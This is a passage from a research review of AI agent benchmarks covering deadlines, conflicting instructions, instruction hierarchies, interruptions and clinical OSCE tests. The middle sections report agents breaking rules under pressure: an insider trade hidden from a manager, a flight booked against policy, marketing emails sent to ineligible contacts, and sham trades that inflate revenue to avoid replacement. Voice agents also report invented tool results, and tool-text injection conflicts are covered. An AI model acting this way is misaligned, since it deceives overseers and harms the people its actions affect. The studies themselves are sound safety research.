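GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42.1%, but scored 0.0% on the time-sensitive tasks. With low effort it scored 2.3% on them, and with minimal effort 5.2%. When the researchers stopped counting generation time, the high-effort score rose to 34.4%, so slowness accounted for about a third of its failures. Reasoning didn't lower the score of Claude 4 Sonnet, which got 8.5% with thinking and 8.1% without.

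There are few newer scores. The latest submission on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* is from September 2025, and the best result there on time-sensitive tasks is 8.5%. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports overall scores of about 6% to 12% for DeepSeek-v3.2 on a smaller version of Gaia2, but it used a different setup and gives no separate score for time-sensitive tasks. The 0.0% score is from a 2025 model, so *Realtime-Bench* is better evidence about current models.

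Gaia2's clock also makes scores depend on the company serving the model. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a simulated workplace, avoids this by advancing time according to the agent's actions. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but the agent loses no time by thinking longer between actions.

### When does more thinking help?

With a fixed deadline, more thinking helps if its on-time answers are worth more in total than those from a faster mode. At the 2.1-second deadline in Haiku's main replay, 45% of thinking answers arrived on time and were worth 0.051 on average, or 0.023 per decision. Fast answers delivered about twice as much, 0.048 per decision, because 96% arrived on time and were worth 0.050 on average. If the deadline had been long enough for every answer to count, thinking would have delivered 0.161 per decision, about three times the 0.050 from fast answers.

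When a decision stays in force, the rate of change takes the place of the deadline. Suppose a model is right with probability $U$, takes $L$ seconds to answer, and each right decision lasts $D$ seconds on average. As long as $L$ is shorter than the time between changes, its in-force accuracy is roughly

$$U\left(1-\frac{L}{D}\right)$$

With the accuracies and response times that Lin and Wang measured, Astra overtakes Jev once $D$ exceeds about six seconds. At the benchmark's slowest setting, where a right decision stays right for about 21 seconds on average, the formula gives 89% for Astra and 62% for Jev, close to the measured 87.5% and 61.6%.

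Under a deadline, more reasoning can help or hurt a model's performance. On the paused clock in *Realtime-Bench*, higher reasoning effort helped all six models tested. On the token clock, it raised Kimi K3's success from 24% to 36% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 44% to 30%. Ideally, a model would adjust its reasoning to the time available, but this requires some sense of how long its work takes. In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of the task's complexity, and both Sol and Claude Opus 5 usually overestimated how long tasks would take. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) attributes agents' poor performance under time pressure to training in environments that wait for them to act, and proposes training them in environments that keep changing while they reason.

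## What do models do when instructions conflict?

A deadline can also clash with another instruction. Suppose a traveller has to be in Tokyo by 9:00, the travel policy forbids flying, and the fastest train arrives five hours late. An agent can meet the deadline only by breaking the policy. The agent should report the conflict so that someone with the authority can change the deadline or the policy.

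If one person asks for an email that is exactly five sentences long and also at least ten, the model should ask which they want. If the conflicting instructions come from sources of different rank, it should give priority to the higher-ranked source. For example, suppose a company tells its assistant not to share project details with outsiders, and an employee then asks it to answer new emails. If an outsider has emailed to ask for a release date, the assistant should reply without giving the date.

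### Contradictory requests from one person

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) inserted contradictions into 100 tasks such as writing emails, stories and reviews. GPT-4o first added requirements on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style to each task. It then wrote new requirements that each contradicted an existing one, and human annotators revised any that didn't clearly do so, such as "The email must be brief" paired with a limit of 150–200 words. The researchers added one or more of the new requirements to the end of the task.

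Detection was measured separately from what models told the user. Models only had to say whether an instruction contained a conflict, and at least half of the instructions did not. The score, F1, combines the share of real conflicts a model found with the share of its "yes" answers that were right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 67.1%, barely above the roughly 66% a model would get by always answering "yes".

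When the same models received conflicting instructions as ordinary tasks, they seldom mentioned the problem. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it told the user about the conflict in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and stating which interpretation it had chosen in 9%. Models were also more likely to meet a requirement that came later in the instruction, so the order of a user's requirements may determine which one is met.

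A prompt telling models to look for conflicts and ask about them worked, but it also produced needless questions.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without prompt | With prompt | Asked when there was no conflict, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

If a needless question were as bad as a silently broken requirement, the prompt would be worth using for GPT-4o only when more than about 30% of requests contained a conflict. If a needless question were a tenth as bad, the threshold would be about 4%.

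Most of these models are old, but *Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar gap when it gave models two incompatible personas of equal authority. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, models raised the conflict in 96% of replies, though only 33% called the personas incompatible and the rest mentioned a tension. During ordinary tasks, 7% of replies called the personas incompatible, 43% mentioned a tension and 50% mentioned neither. A direct question encourages models to look for a conflict, so the 96% probably overstates how often they notice one unprompted.

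### Instructions of different rank

Developers settle many conflicts in advance with an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instruction sources that says whose instruction wins. A common order puts the system instructions, which the company running the assistant writes, above the user's requests, and those above any text that tools return. A lower-ranked instruction loses only if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If $I$ is the set of all instructions that apply, the model should follow

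$$A=\{\,i\in I:\ \text{no higher-ranked } j\in I \text{ conflicts with } i\,\}$$

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide this into three stages, each of which can fail:

1. **Identifying the instructions.** The assistant overlooks the company's ban on sharing project details. This stage depends on context, because the outsider's email is only information if the employee wants a summary of the inbox, but becomes a request if the employee wants replies.
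2. **Resolving the conflict.** The assistant knows about the ban but gives priority to the request for a reply.
3. **Carrying out the result.** The assistant concludes that it must withhold the release date and then includes it anyway.

To find where models fail, Kariyappa and Suh placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between two conflicting instructions. A program checked each answer, and a language model read the reasoning behind the failures to find the first stage that went wrong. With no exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed to resolve conflicts over rules such as word counts. As the conversation grew longer, it increasingly failed to identify the earlier instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety rules came mainly from the last stage. In one case, a model's reasoning noted that the answer must not contain a secret code, but the answer contained it. A reasoning trace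 is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer, so these diagnoses are less certain than the pass rates.

Models can often spot a violation that they don't avoid. In a test with Gemma 4 31B, the system instructions required English and the user later asked for French. The share of answers in English fell from 61.7% with one intervening exchange to 0% with eight, yet the model detected the conflict almost perfectly when asked to look for it. Across three models, violations of such rules fell by 81–99% when the model reviewed its own draft and rewrote it if necessary. The review raised the median response time by 48%, which matters where late answers lose their value.

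#### How often models follow the ranking

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, with five runs each. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models upheld system instructions against the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user's instructions against text from tools in 69.6%. They succeeded on 96.6% and 98.3% of tasks without a conflict, so most of the failures come from the conflicts rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

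The conflicts with tool text imitate attacks in which an outsider plants instructions to redirect an agent. Doing well in conflicts with users doesn't guarantee that a model will resist these attacks. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% in conflicts with users and 61.2% in conflicts with tool text. Models also resisted unauthorised actions more often than attempts to change the format of their answers. Detailed warnings about tool text raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the effect varied between models. Two that started near 31% reached 89% and 35%.

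Real deployments may need more than three ranks, for example when a coding agent receives guidelines from a company, a team and several tools. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 853 tasks whose instructions were labelled with up to 12 ranks. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%.

These scores are low partly because missing one instruction fails the whole task. About half the tasks had an average of 13 binding instructions. A model that had an independent 94% chance of obeying each of 13 instructions would pass only 45% of such tasks. To isolate the effect of the hierarchy, the team kept the number of binding instructions fixed and raised the number of ranks from 6, with no conflicts, to 12, with up to 11 conflicts. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model. Because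 ranks and conflicts increased together, the experiment can't show which lowered accuracy.

A model can also score well just because it prefers what the higher-ranked instruction asks for. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, controlled for this by testing 41 pairs of contradictory requirements both ways round. For example, the system demanded JSON (a data format) and the user plain prose in one run, and the reverse in another. They also put both demands in the user's message to see which one the model followed when they had equal rank. The difference between the results with and without a ranking measures the effect of rank.

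| Effect of rank | Models | Change in how often the model follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the ranking | Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 E4B | +0.45, +0.20, +0.19 |
| Ignore it | Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 E2B | +0.02, −0.03 |
| Reverse it | Two Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B | −0.29, −0.26, −0.15 |

Each of the eight models met at least 94% of the requirements when nothing contradicted them. When instructions conflicted, the models followed the system instruction in 10% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Gemma 3 27B may ignore the priority of system instructions because its input format merges them into the user's message. The pattern may not hold for the strongest models or for safety rules, since all eight are open models and the requirements concern form and style.

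Models don't always choose between conflicting instructions. In *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), the very small Qwen3-0.6B, answering without reasoning first, chose one in only about half of its usable replies. It left the conflict unresolved in 34% and took no action in 11%. A simple pass rate would count both kinds of reply as failures, although holding off may do less harm than obeying the wrong source.

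### Targets that require breaking a rule

Agents sometimes break rules they would otherwise follow when their instructions stress a target. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) recounts an early example in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader under pressure from its manager. It made an illegal insider trade and concealed the reason in its report.

Newer experiments compare runs with and without pressure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) gave eight models a trading target that rose every ten periods. No model broke the rules while a lawful trade could still meet the target. Once the target rose beyond that point, the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%, and it was still 84.0% in the next phase. The agents could instead have missed the target and said so. The violation rate stayed at 0% in a control that differed only in keeping the target fixed, which is strong evidence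 that the rising target caused the violations.

Urgency and scarce resources have a similar effect. The Tokyo trip comes from *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), in which Jiang and Tang added strict rules to travel, web and tool-use tasks so that the obvious way to succeed broke a rule. The agent tried every train, wrote that the urgency justified an exception, and booked a flight. Without the urgent wording, it reported that no permitted route existed.

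GPT-4o passed 71.1% of the rule checks under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure, while its success at reaching the goal rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate also fell, from 69.2% to 46.8%, but so did its success at reaching the goal. Both models failed about 30% of the checks even under low pressure. Stating the rules more prominently raised Qwen3-32B's pass rate under high pressure from 32.8% to 40.9%, but GPT-4o did slightly worse, at 51.1%. Jiang and Tang argue that better reasoning makes models more prone to excuse violations, but their evidence is weak because it rests on GPT-4o's ratings of five models' written reasoning.

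A group of agents can break a rule without any one of them exceeding its own limit. *EAIR* (2026) simulated customer-service agents that could each approve payments of up to $20, with a shared cap of $40 per quarter. The group exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of these the excess came from several payments that were each permitted. Stronger pressure raised the average total from $62.83 to $71.96, but the agents met their service target only 7.3% of the time at both pressure levels. Every run applied some pressure, so the study can't show how often the agents would have overspent without it.

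#### A dissatisfied manager

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested whether clearer deployment instructions help. An agent at a fictional Hong Kong investment firm had to email quarterly results to clients. Only 14 of the firm's 415 contacts were eligible, meaning they were existing clients, professional investors and willing to receive marketing. After each attempt, a simulated manager complained about the low number of recipients but never gave permission to email anyone else. In the strongest message, the manager asked for "a serious number by end of day". One version of the agent's instructions specified who was eligible, while the other described the agent only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting.

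| Manager's complaints | Eligibility in the instructions | Runs in which the agent widened the audience and emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stated | 0 of 10 |
| Three | Stated | 2 of 15 |
| Six | Stated | 4 of 15 |
| Six | Not stated | 13 of 15 |

With vague instructions, the agent emailed up to 220 people. Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 4 and 13, but it could easily explain the difference between the results for three and six complaints. In all 30 runs with six complaints, the agent also searched for contacts outside the permitted group, so counting only the emails would miss how close it came to breaking the rule in the runs where it didn't.

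The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm with vague instructions came from pressure, because Voroshilov didn't test those instructions without a complaining manager. If nobody has told the agent who is eligible, it faces missing information as well as a conflict. It could ask, but the simulated manager answered questions about consent by telling it to look in the system.

Voroshilov concludes that deployment practice, not model capability, determines compliance. The results are evidence that clear instructions matter, but the main study used only one model, so it can't rule out large differences between models. Software that checked each email against the stated purpose before sending it prevented all unlawful contact, even when the agent's instructions were vague. Voroshilov, who developed these controls, has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

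#### CoffeeBench

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between models given the same target. Six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two shops, and trade for 90 simulated days. The researchers saw no misconduct when the agents' only goal was to maximise profit. No tested roaster traded with its rival or sent it a message.

The researchers then ran 30-day simulations in which both roasters had a revenue target of $20,000, more than any model had earned in that time without a target. They told each agent that it would be replaced if it missed the target, that no other measure would count in its evaluation, and that it could choose its own method. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra, which ran one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kg. Each would record $30,000 in revenue, but neither would gain anything.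 Whether the trade happened depended on the model running the rival.

| Rival roaster | Runs with inflated trades under a revenue target | Under a profit target, without revaluing stock | Under a profit target, with stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

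Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused because the sales would have "no real economic substance". Under a profit target, inflated trades worked only while the firms could keep the overpriced coffee on their books at the purchase price. Once the simulation revalued stock at the end of each run, these trades became rare. The two Astra agents instead sold specialty coffee to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

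Three runs per pair are too few for precise rates, and the revenue instructions not only changed the target but also told agents to disregard everything else. Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or banned fraud eliminated the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the target by lawful means such as selling below cost.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested agents in 40 scenarios that pressured them to reach a performance target. Models often judged their own actions unethical when they reviewed them afterwards, which suggests that ignorance of the rules doesn't fully explain the violations.

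### Does every conflict have a right answer?

*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) questions whether such conflicts can be solved. If some can't, a test score may measure only how much a model agrees with the test's designer.

A model can't write an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten, but it can still handle the request well or badly. *ConInstruct* avoids part of the difficulty of judging the response by scoring whether the model tells the user about the conflict, not which length it picks. The researchers prefer that the model ask which instruction to follow rather than choose one and explain why, but users may not always agree. For a short draft, five sentences and a note about the contradiction could be more useful than a question.

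Tests of the instruction hierarchy have a right answer once someone has set the ranking. Zhang and colleagues assigned ranks at random, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues swapped the two demands, so a model can't score well on either test just by favoring particular instructions. These tests measure whether a model follows a given ranking, not whether the ranking is wise. No single ranking suits every system. McCauley and colleagues point out that a company may tell its assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker, whose decisions then carry the company's authority even though they arrive as text from a tool.

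Designers' choices can still change the scores. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, strengthening the system instructions raised models' average compliance with them from 78.3% to 93.2% when users directly asked for something that conflicted. When the instructions also prescribed how to refuse, the score fell to 85.0%, because models had to both follow the original rule and refuse in the required way. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. Some of those failures may have been safe refusals that didn't follow the prescribed form.

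When a target is impossible to meet, the law or a written policy often determines what the model should do. Hong Kong's consent rules applied to Voroshilov's agent whether or not its instructions mentioned them. *CoffeeBench* is more open to the objection, because the simulation allowed the inflated trades and the original instructions didn't forbid them. Calling them misconduct relies on ordinary accounting standards, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied without being told to.

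The objection is hardest to answer when the conflicting sources have equal rank and nobody can choose between them. If the doctor's two superiors in the emergency-department example are equals, a grader who accepts only one of their orders, whether to keep patients or to free beds, is imposing a preference. The grader can still check whether the doctor told both superiors that their orders conflict.

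## Can agents continue correctly after an interruption?

An agent that stops to report a conflict has to resume its work once someone has resolved the conflict. Other interruptions are unplanned, as when a user changes their mind, a connection drops or a program crashes. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, treats such interruptions as inevitable in runs of 12 to 24 hours.

Suppose an agent sends a $4,000 payment to a supplier, and the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. To continue correctly, the agent must know four things:

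- What it has done. It has checked the invoice against the order.
- What it has only attempted. It has sent the payment request but doesn't know whether the bank acted on it.
- What has changed. The supplier has since sent a corrected invoice for $3,600.
- What it still owes. The accountant is waiting for a receipt.

The attempted payment is the hardest to deal with. If the agent pays again, the supplier may receive the money twice, and if it assumes that the payment went through, the supplier may receive nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that the first payment went through, $D$ the loss from paying twice and $U$ the loss from not paying. Paying again has an expected loss of $pD$, and assuming success has one of $(1-p)U$. Looking up the payment first avoids both, so the value of that information is

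$$\min\big(pD,\,(1-p)U\big)$$

With $p=0.5$, $D=40$ and $U=100$, this comes to 20.

### Why safe retries are not enough

Software engineers prevent double payments by making requests idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect. The agent can attach an identifier to the payment so that the bank ignores a second request with the same identifier. This works only if the bank checks identifiers and the agent reuses the same one when it retries the payment after a restart.

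The supplier then can't be paid twice, but the agent's records still show only an unanswered request. If that request never reached the bank, the supplier hasn't been paid at all. The agent has to check its records against the bank's to find out.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested these safeguards by dropping or delaying replies after an agent's action had taken effect. The actions were adding an alert, updating a support ticket and changing the status of a case. The table shows the results on Linux. Three simpler versions of the software, with neither safeguard, all had the results in the first row.

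| Safeguards | Action repeated | Outcome unknown | Eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Idempotency | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Idempotency and reconciliation | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The simpler versions didn't repeat every action, because the target system wouldn't change a case's status twice. In another set of trials, where the program crashed after acting or received the same request twice, the simpler versions repeated 117 of 200 actions, while the full version repeated none.

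The last two rows differ partly because of the design. Without reconciliation, the software reported an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of sending it again. In systems that answer a repeated request with the original result, a safe retry would also tell the agent what had happened.

The safeguards slowed the software, and the full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The full version also did not mark an action as complete without a saved record, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. All the trials reused recorded model responses from 24 cases, so they are far from independent. They also test only the software around the model, and can't show whether a model would look up the payment on its own.

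Planned pauses can cause repeated actions too. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) examined software that holds an agent's action until a person approves it. After approval, the tool correctly ran once. When the testers resumed the agent again with an edited decision, the tool ran a second time with the old value.

### Users who change the request

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduced InterruptBench, which has 165 tasks on simulated websites for shopping, store management, maps, coding and discussion. The agent starts with a request that is incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. The user then adds, revises or retracts a requirement partway through the task, by default after 60% of the steps the agent took in an uninterrupted run. By then the agent has filled in forms and opened pages for the old request, unlike a chatbot that receives its instructions gradually.

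The table gives the share of tasks completed. The figures in parentheses are for runs in which the agent never received the user's message but still had to satisfy the final request.

| Model | Requirement added | Revised | Retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
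| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The agents clearly used the messages, but the comparison doesn't measure how much harm the interruption did. Measuring that would require the same agents to attempt the final request from the start. Opus failed almost half the tasks, and some of them may have been too hard for it even without an interruption.

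One failure did come from the interruption. An agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland, a local art museum, instead. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the old route.

When a requirement was added, agents wrote more but took about the same number of actions. The average number of actions changed by between −1.0 and +0.8 per task, while output rose by 8% for Opus and 44% for Haiku. After a revision or retraction, most models took fewer actions than in the runs without the message, but the uninterrupted agents were pursuing the wrong request, so this comparison doesn't show that interruptions save work.

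In a harder version, the agent needed three messages to learn the full request. Opus completed 42% of tasks after all three messages, compared with 52–55% when a single message was enough. Haiku and Sonnet showed no clear drop. Zou and colleagues also conclude that stronger models perform better with late interruptions and weaker ones with early interruptions. That result needs checking, because their table lists identical scores for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four interruption points.

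### Interrupted voice agents

A voice agent must also keep track of how much the user has heard. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial agents as they read out five-item reports. A simulated user interrupted to request a pause or ask a question. The agents had instructions to resume afterwards, and each faced 20 cases of both kinds.

| Agent | Resumed after a pause | Items omitted | Resumed after a question | Items omitted |
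|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 7% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 6% | 55% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 43% | 70% | 66% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 8% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 5% | 78% | 0% | 80% |
| Average | 74% | 27% | 49% | 51% |

Every agent answered the user's question, but on average they returned to the report only about half the time. Gemini resumed after 90% of pauses but still left out 43% of the required items. One possible cause is that an agent's audio can reach the user's device before the device plays it. If the agent treats all the audio it has sent as heard, it will skip any items that hadn't played before the interruption.

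Agents also lost track of earlier requests when the user added a new one while tools were still running. They reported the added result in 75–100% of cases, depending on the agent, but on average they reported every result in 59% of these conversations, compared with 80% when the user made no change. After a user changed a request, Grok and Gemini sometimes reported invented results for tools that hadn't finished.

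*IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) places interruptions inside workflows with a fixed order of steps, such as an insurance claim. It has 428 interruption points in 45 scripted conversations. The six types of interruption are a relevant remark, an impatient request to skip ahead, a correction, a change of topic, an objection, and a filler such as "mm-hm". The tested model receives the conversation up to the interruption and produces one reply.

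A judge model scored each reply in two ways. Task fulfilment is the share of replies the judge preferred to GPT-4o Audio's for moving the task forward. Recovery quality is the share that met every criterion for the type of interruption, such as accepting a correction without argument. Among the 27 configurations tested, GPT Realtime 2 had the highest task fulfilment (73%) but a recovery quality of 62%. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the highest recovery quality (70%) and a task fulfilment of 59%.

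The filler was the hardest type for many models, even though the agent only has to finish its sentence. OpenAI's models did so in 7–31% of cases and the Gemini 2.5 models in 62–68%, but the newer Gemini 3 models managed only 13–32%. Some models made the more serious mistake of jumping to a different step of the workflow, while others repeated the sentence or said something like "Glad you're following along!", which is irritating but does little harm.

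In *IHBench*, OpenAI's and Google's models handled 65–90% of topic changes correctly, which seems to conflict with the low resumption rates after questions in *Joi-Bench-Task*. A likely reason is that the *IHBench* models receive a transcript that already ends where the user cut in, whereas a live agent has to work out where that happened. The *IHBench* models also need to produce only one good reply, not a finished report. The judge agreed with human annotators on 71% of recovery decisions, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, so individual verdicts are uncertain. The rankings are more reliable, because the judge and the annotators ranked the five models they both rated in the same order.

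### Interruptions during reasoning

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models partway through a single answer. They recorded open models' reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, cut it off at points between 10% and 90% of its length, and had the models continue from there. Each interruption was an order to answer immediately, a request to hurry, or a change to the problem.

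When models had to answer immediately, they generally did better the more reasoning they had already completed. When interrupted early on hard problems, they often kept reasoning inside the answer, or in code comments for programming tasks. This could make the answer ten times its normal length, so someone who needed it immediately would still have had to wait. Asking models to hurry did little harm on easy problems but lowered accuracy by up to 30% on hard ones, mainly because some models stopped reasoning almost immediately.

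Changes to the problem lowered accuracy the most, by up to 60% when they came late. In one programming problem, the correction was that a jury's scores start at 1 instead of 0. Models often doubted that such corrections were genuine, and this doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors. Wu and colleagues then added a short passage, written as if by the model, saying that it had verified the correction. This removed the loss of accuracy on easier mathematics and reduced it on harder problems.

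The doubt may have been partly reasonable, because the researchers inserted the correction into the model's own reasoning. Sending the correction as a new user message worked better than inserting it without the added passage. That passage might also make a model accept a false correction planted by an attacker. The main results cover only open models, because the interfaces of closed models don't allow such insertions.

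Stopping a model early does little harm if it has already found its answer. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested software that, unlike a user who interrupts, checks an intermediate answer and stops the reasoning once it passes. On 768 questions, this cut the time by 34% and lowered the number of correct answers from 654 to 652.

### Handovers and long gaps

Researchers have only recently begun to test handovers, in which one agent takes over another's unfinished work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 software tasks. The successor received the files alone, the files with a full record of the first agent's actions, or the files with notes about those actions. The extra information cut the median number of steps by 20–59%, depending on the successor and the format.

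It raised success rates less consistently. With Qwen3.6 in both roles, the successor ended with a working solution in 46.4% of cases when given only the files and 52.5% when given the full record. These figures include 61 points at which the first agent had already solved the task, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. At the 110 points where work remained, the three successors finished 14–24% of tasks with only the files and 24–28% with the best of the other formats.

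*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent taking over a task kept to earlier decisions and avoided repeating completed work. In one kind of task, the first agent has already updated the address on an order, and the second should report this without updating it again. GPT-5.4 met every criterion in 58% of 739 simulated tasks when given the full history, 52% when given a structured summary, and 45% when given a recent stretch of conversation as long as the summary. In the tasks it failed with the full history, it missed only about one criterion in eight.

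All these tests resume the work almost immediately, in a nearly unchanged environment. Few tests resume it days later, when a price may have risen, an approval may have expired, or the user may have finished the job by hand.

Crashes in the middle of an action also need more testing with live models. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) shut agents down between turns and checked whether a restarted agent could recall a code from the earlier conversation. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) killed a program while it was waiting for a reply, but not while it was changing an outside system. *StateM* (2026) describes software that uses saved records to restore the stage an agent had reached, but the software can't recover unsaved work or automatically undo an outside action. After a crash during the supplier's payment, the software could return the agent to the payment step, but the agent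 would still have to check with the bank whether the money had moved.

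## How do clinical examinations with patient actors test AI?

After a dropped connection, a payment agent can look up the missing fact in the bank's records. A doctor often has to get missing facts from the patient, who may not know which ones matter and may mention them only when asked. Many medical benchmarks skip this step by giving the model a vignette, a short written case description that already contains the relevant facts. Medical schools have long used patient actors to test whether students can find the facts themselves, and AI researchers have borrowed this method.

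The method is the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a practical examination in which students move through a series of timed stations. At many stations they meet a standardized patient, a person trained to portray a case the same way to every student. The student may have to take a history, examine the patient or explain a treatment, while an examiner scores the performance.

### How the examination works

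Before the OSCE, students typically faced one long case and several short ones, so their results depended partly on which patients they got. In 1975, Ronald Harden and colleagues in Glasgow published a preliminary report on a more structured examination. *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* (Gleeson, 2026) recounts how the examination developed after Harden moved to Dundee. In June 1977, over 100 final-year students there went through 20 surgical stations in one morning. The name, which Gleeson says he coined, appeared in print in 1979.

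Suppose an actor plays a 52-year-old man with a dry cough. The script might contain these instructions:

| What the examinee does | What the actor says |
|---|---|
| Opens the consultation | "I've had a dry cough for three weeks." |
| Asks about fever or coughing up blood | "No, nothing like that." |
| Asks about medicines | "Just a tablet for my blood pressure." |
| Asks which tablet, or when he started it | "Ramipril. I started about a month ago." |
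| Never asks about medicines | Nothing about the tablet |

Ramipril can cause a dry cough. An examinee who asks about the tablet can suspect this and suggest a different drug, while one who doesn't may blame a virus and leave the patient on ramipril. Blaming a virus would be reasonable given the facts the examinee has, but the decision is still poor because one or two more questions would have revealed the likely cause. A vignette that mentioned ramipril would test only whether the examinee knew about the side effect.

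The examiner fills in a checklist of specific actions, such as asking about medicines, gives a global rating of the whole performance, or does both. Checklists depend less on the examiner's personal judgement, though one early examiner complained to Gleeson of "intellectual boredom". With a global rating, the examiner can also give credit for things that are hard to list, such as asking questions in a sensible order. *Is Cronbach's alpha sufficient for assessing the reliability of the OSCE* found correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 between the two kinds of score on an internal medicine examination. *Assessment formats in dental medicine*, an overview of examination methods, considers checklists alone the least suitable option.

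A reliable score needs many stations, because a student who handles a cough well may handle a headache badly. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between examinees. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance between examinees and $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining variance at a single station, which comes from the choice of case, the examiner and chance. With $n$ stations, the reliability is

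$$R=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2/n}$$

*Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* estimated a reliability of 0.7 for an eight-station test of 13 trainee surgeons. This implies that $\sigma_e^2$ was about 3.4 times $\sigma_p^2$, so a single station would have had a reliability of 0.23. The test would need 14 stations for its reliability to exceed 0.8. *Strengthening the planning and design of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* recommends 10 to 20 stations of 5 to 10 minutes each.

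### AMIE in text consultations

Google has used this format since 2024 to test AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a series of research systems built on language models. In the first study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors portrayed 149 cases in text chats with AMIE and with primary care physicians, without knowing which was which. After the chats, AMIE and the physicians each gave a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. AMIE ranked the right condition first more often than the physicians did, and also included it in the top three more often.

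Later studies broadened the task. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), actors could upload skin photographs, laboratory results and heart tracings during the chat. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) extended the cases over several visits, so AMIE had to plan treatment as well as diagnose. AMIE matched or exceeded the physicians in both studies. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), AMIE took the history and drafted a plan but left all individual medical advice to a supervising physician. Its drafts received better ratings than those of clinicians working under the same restriction.

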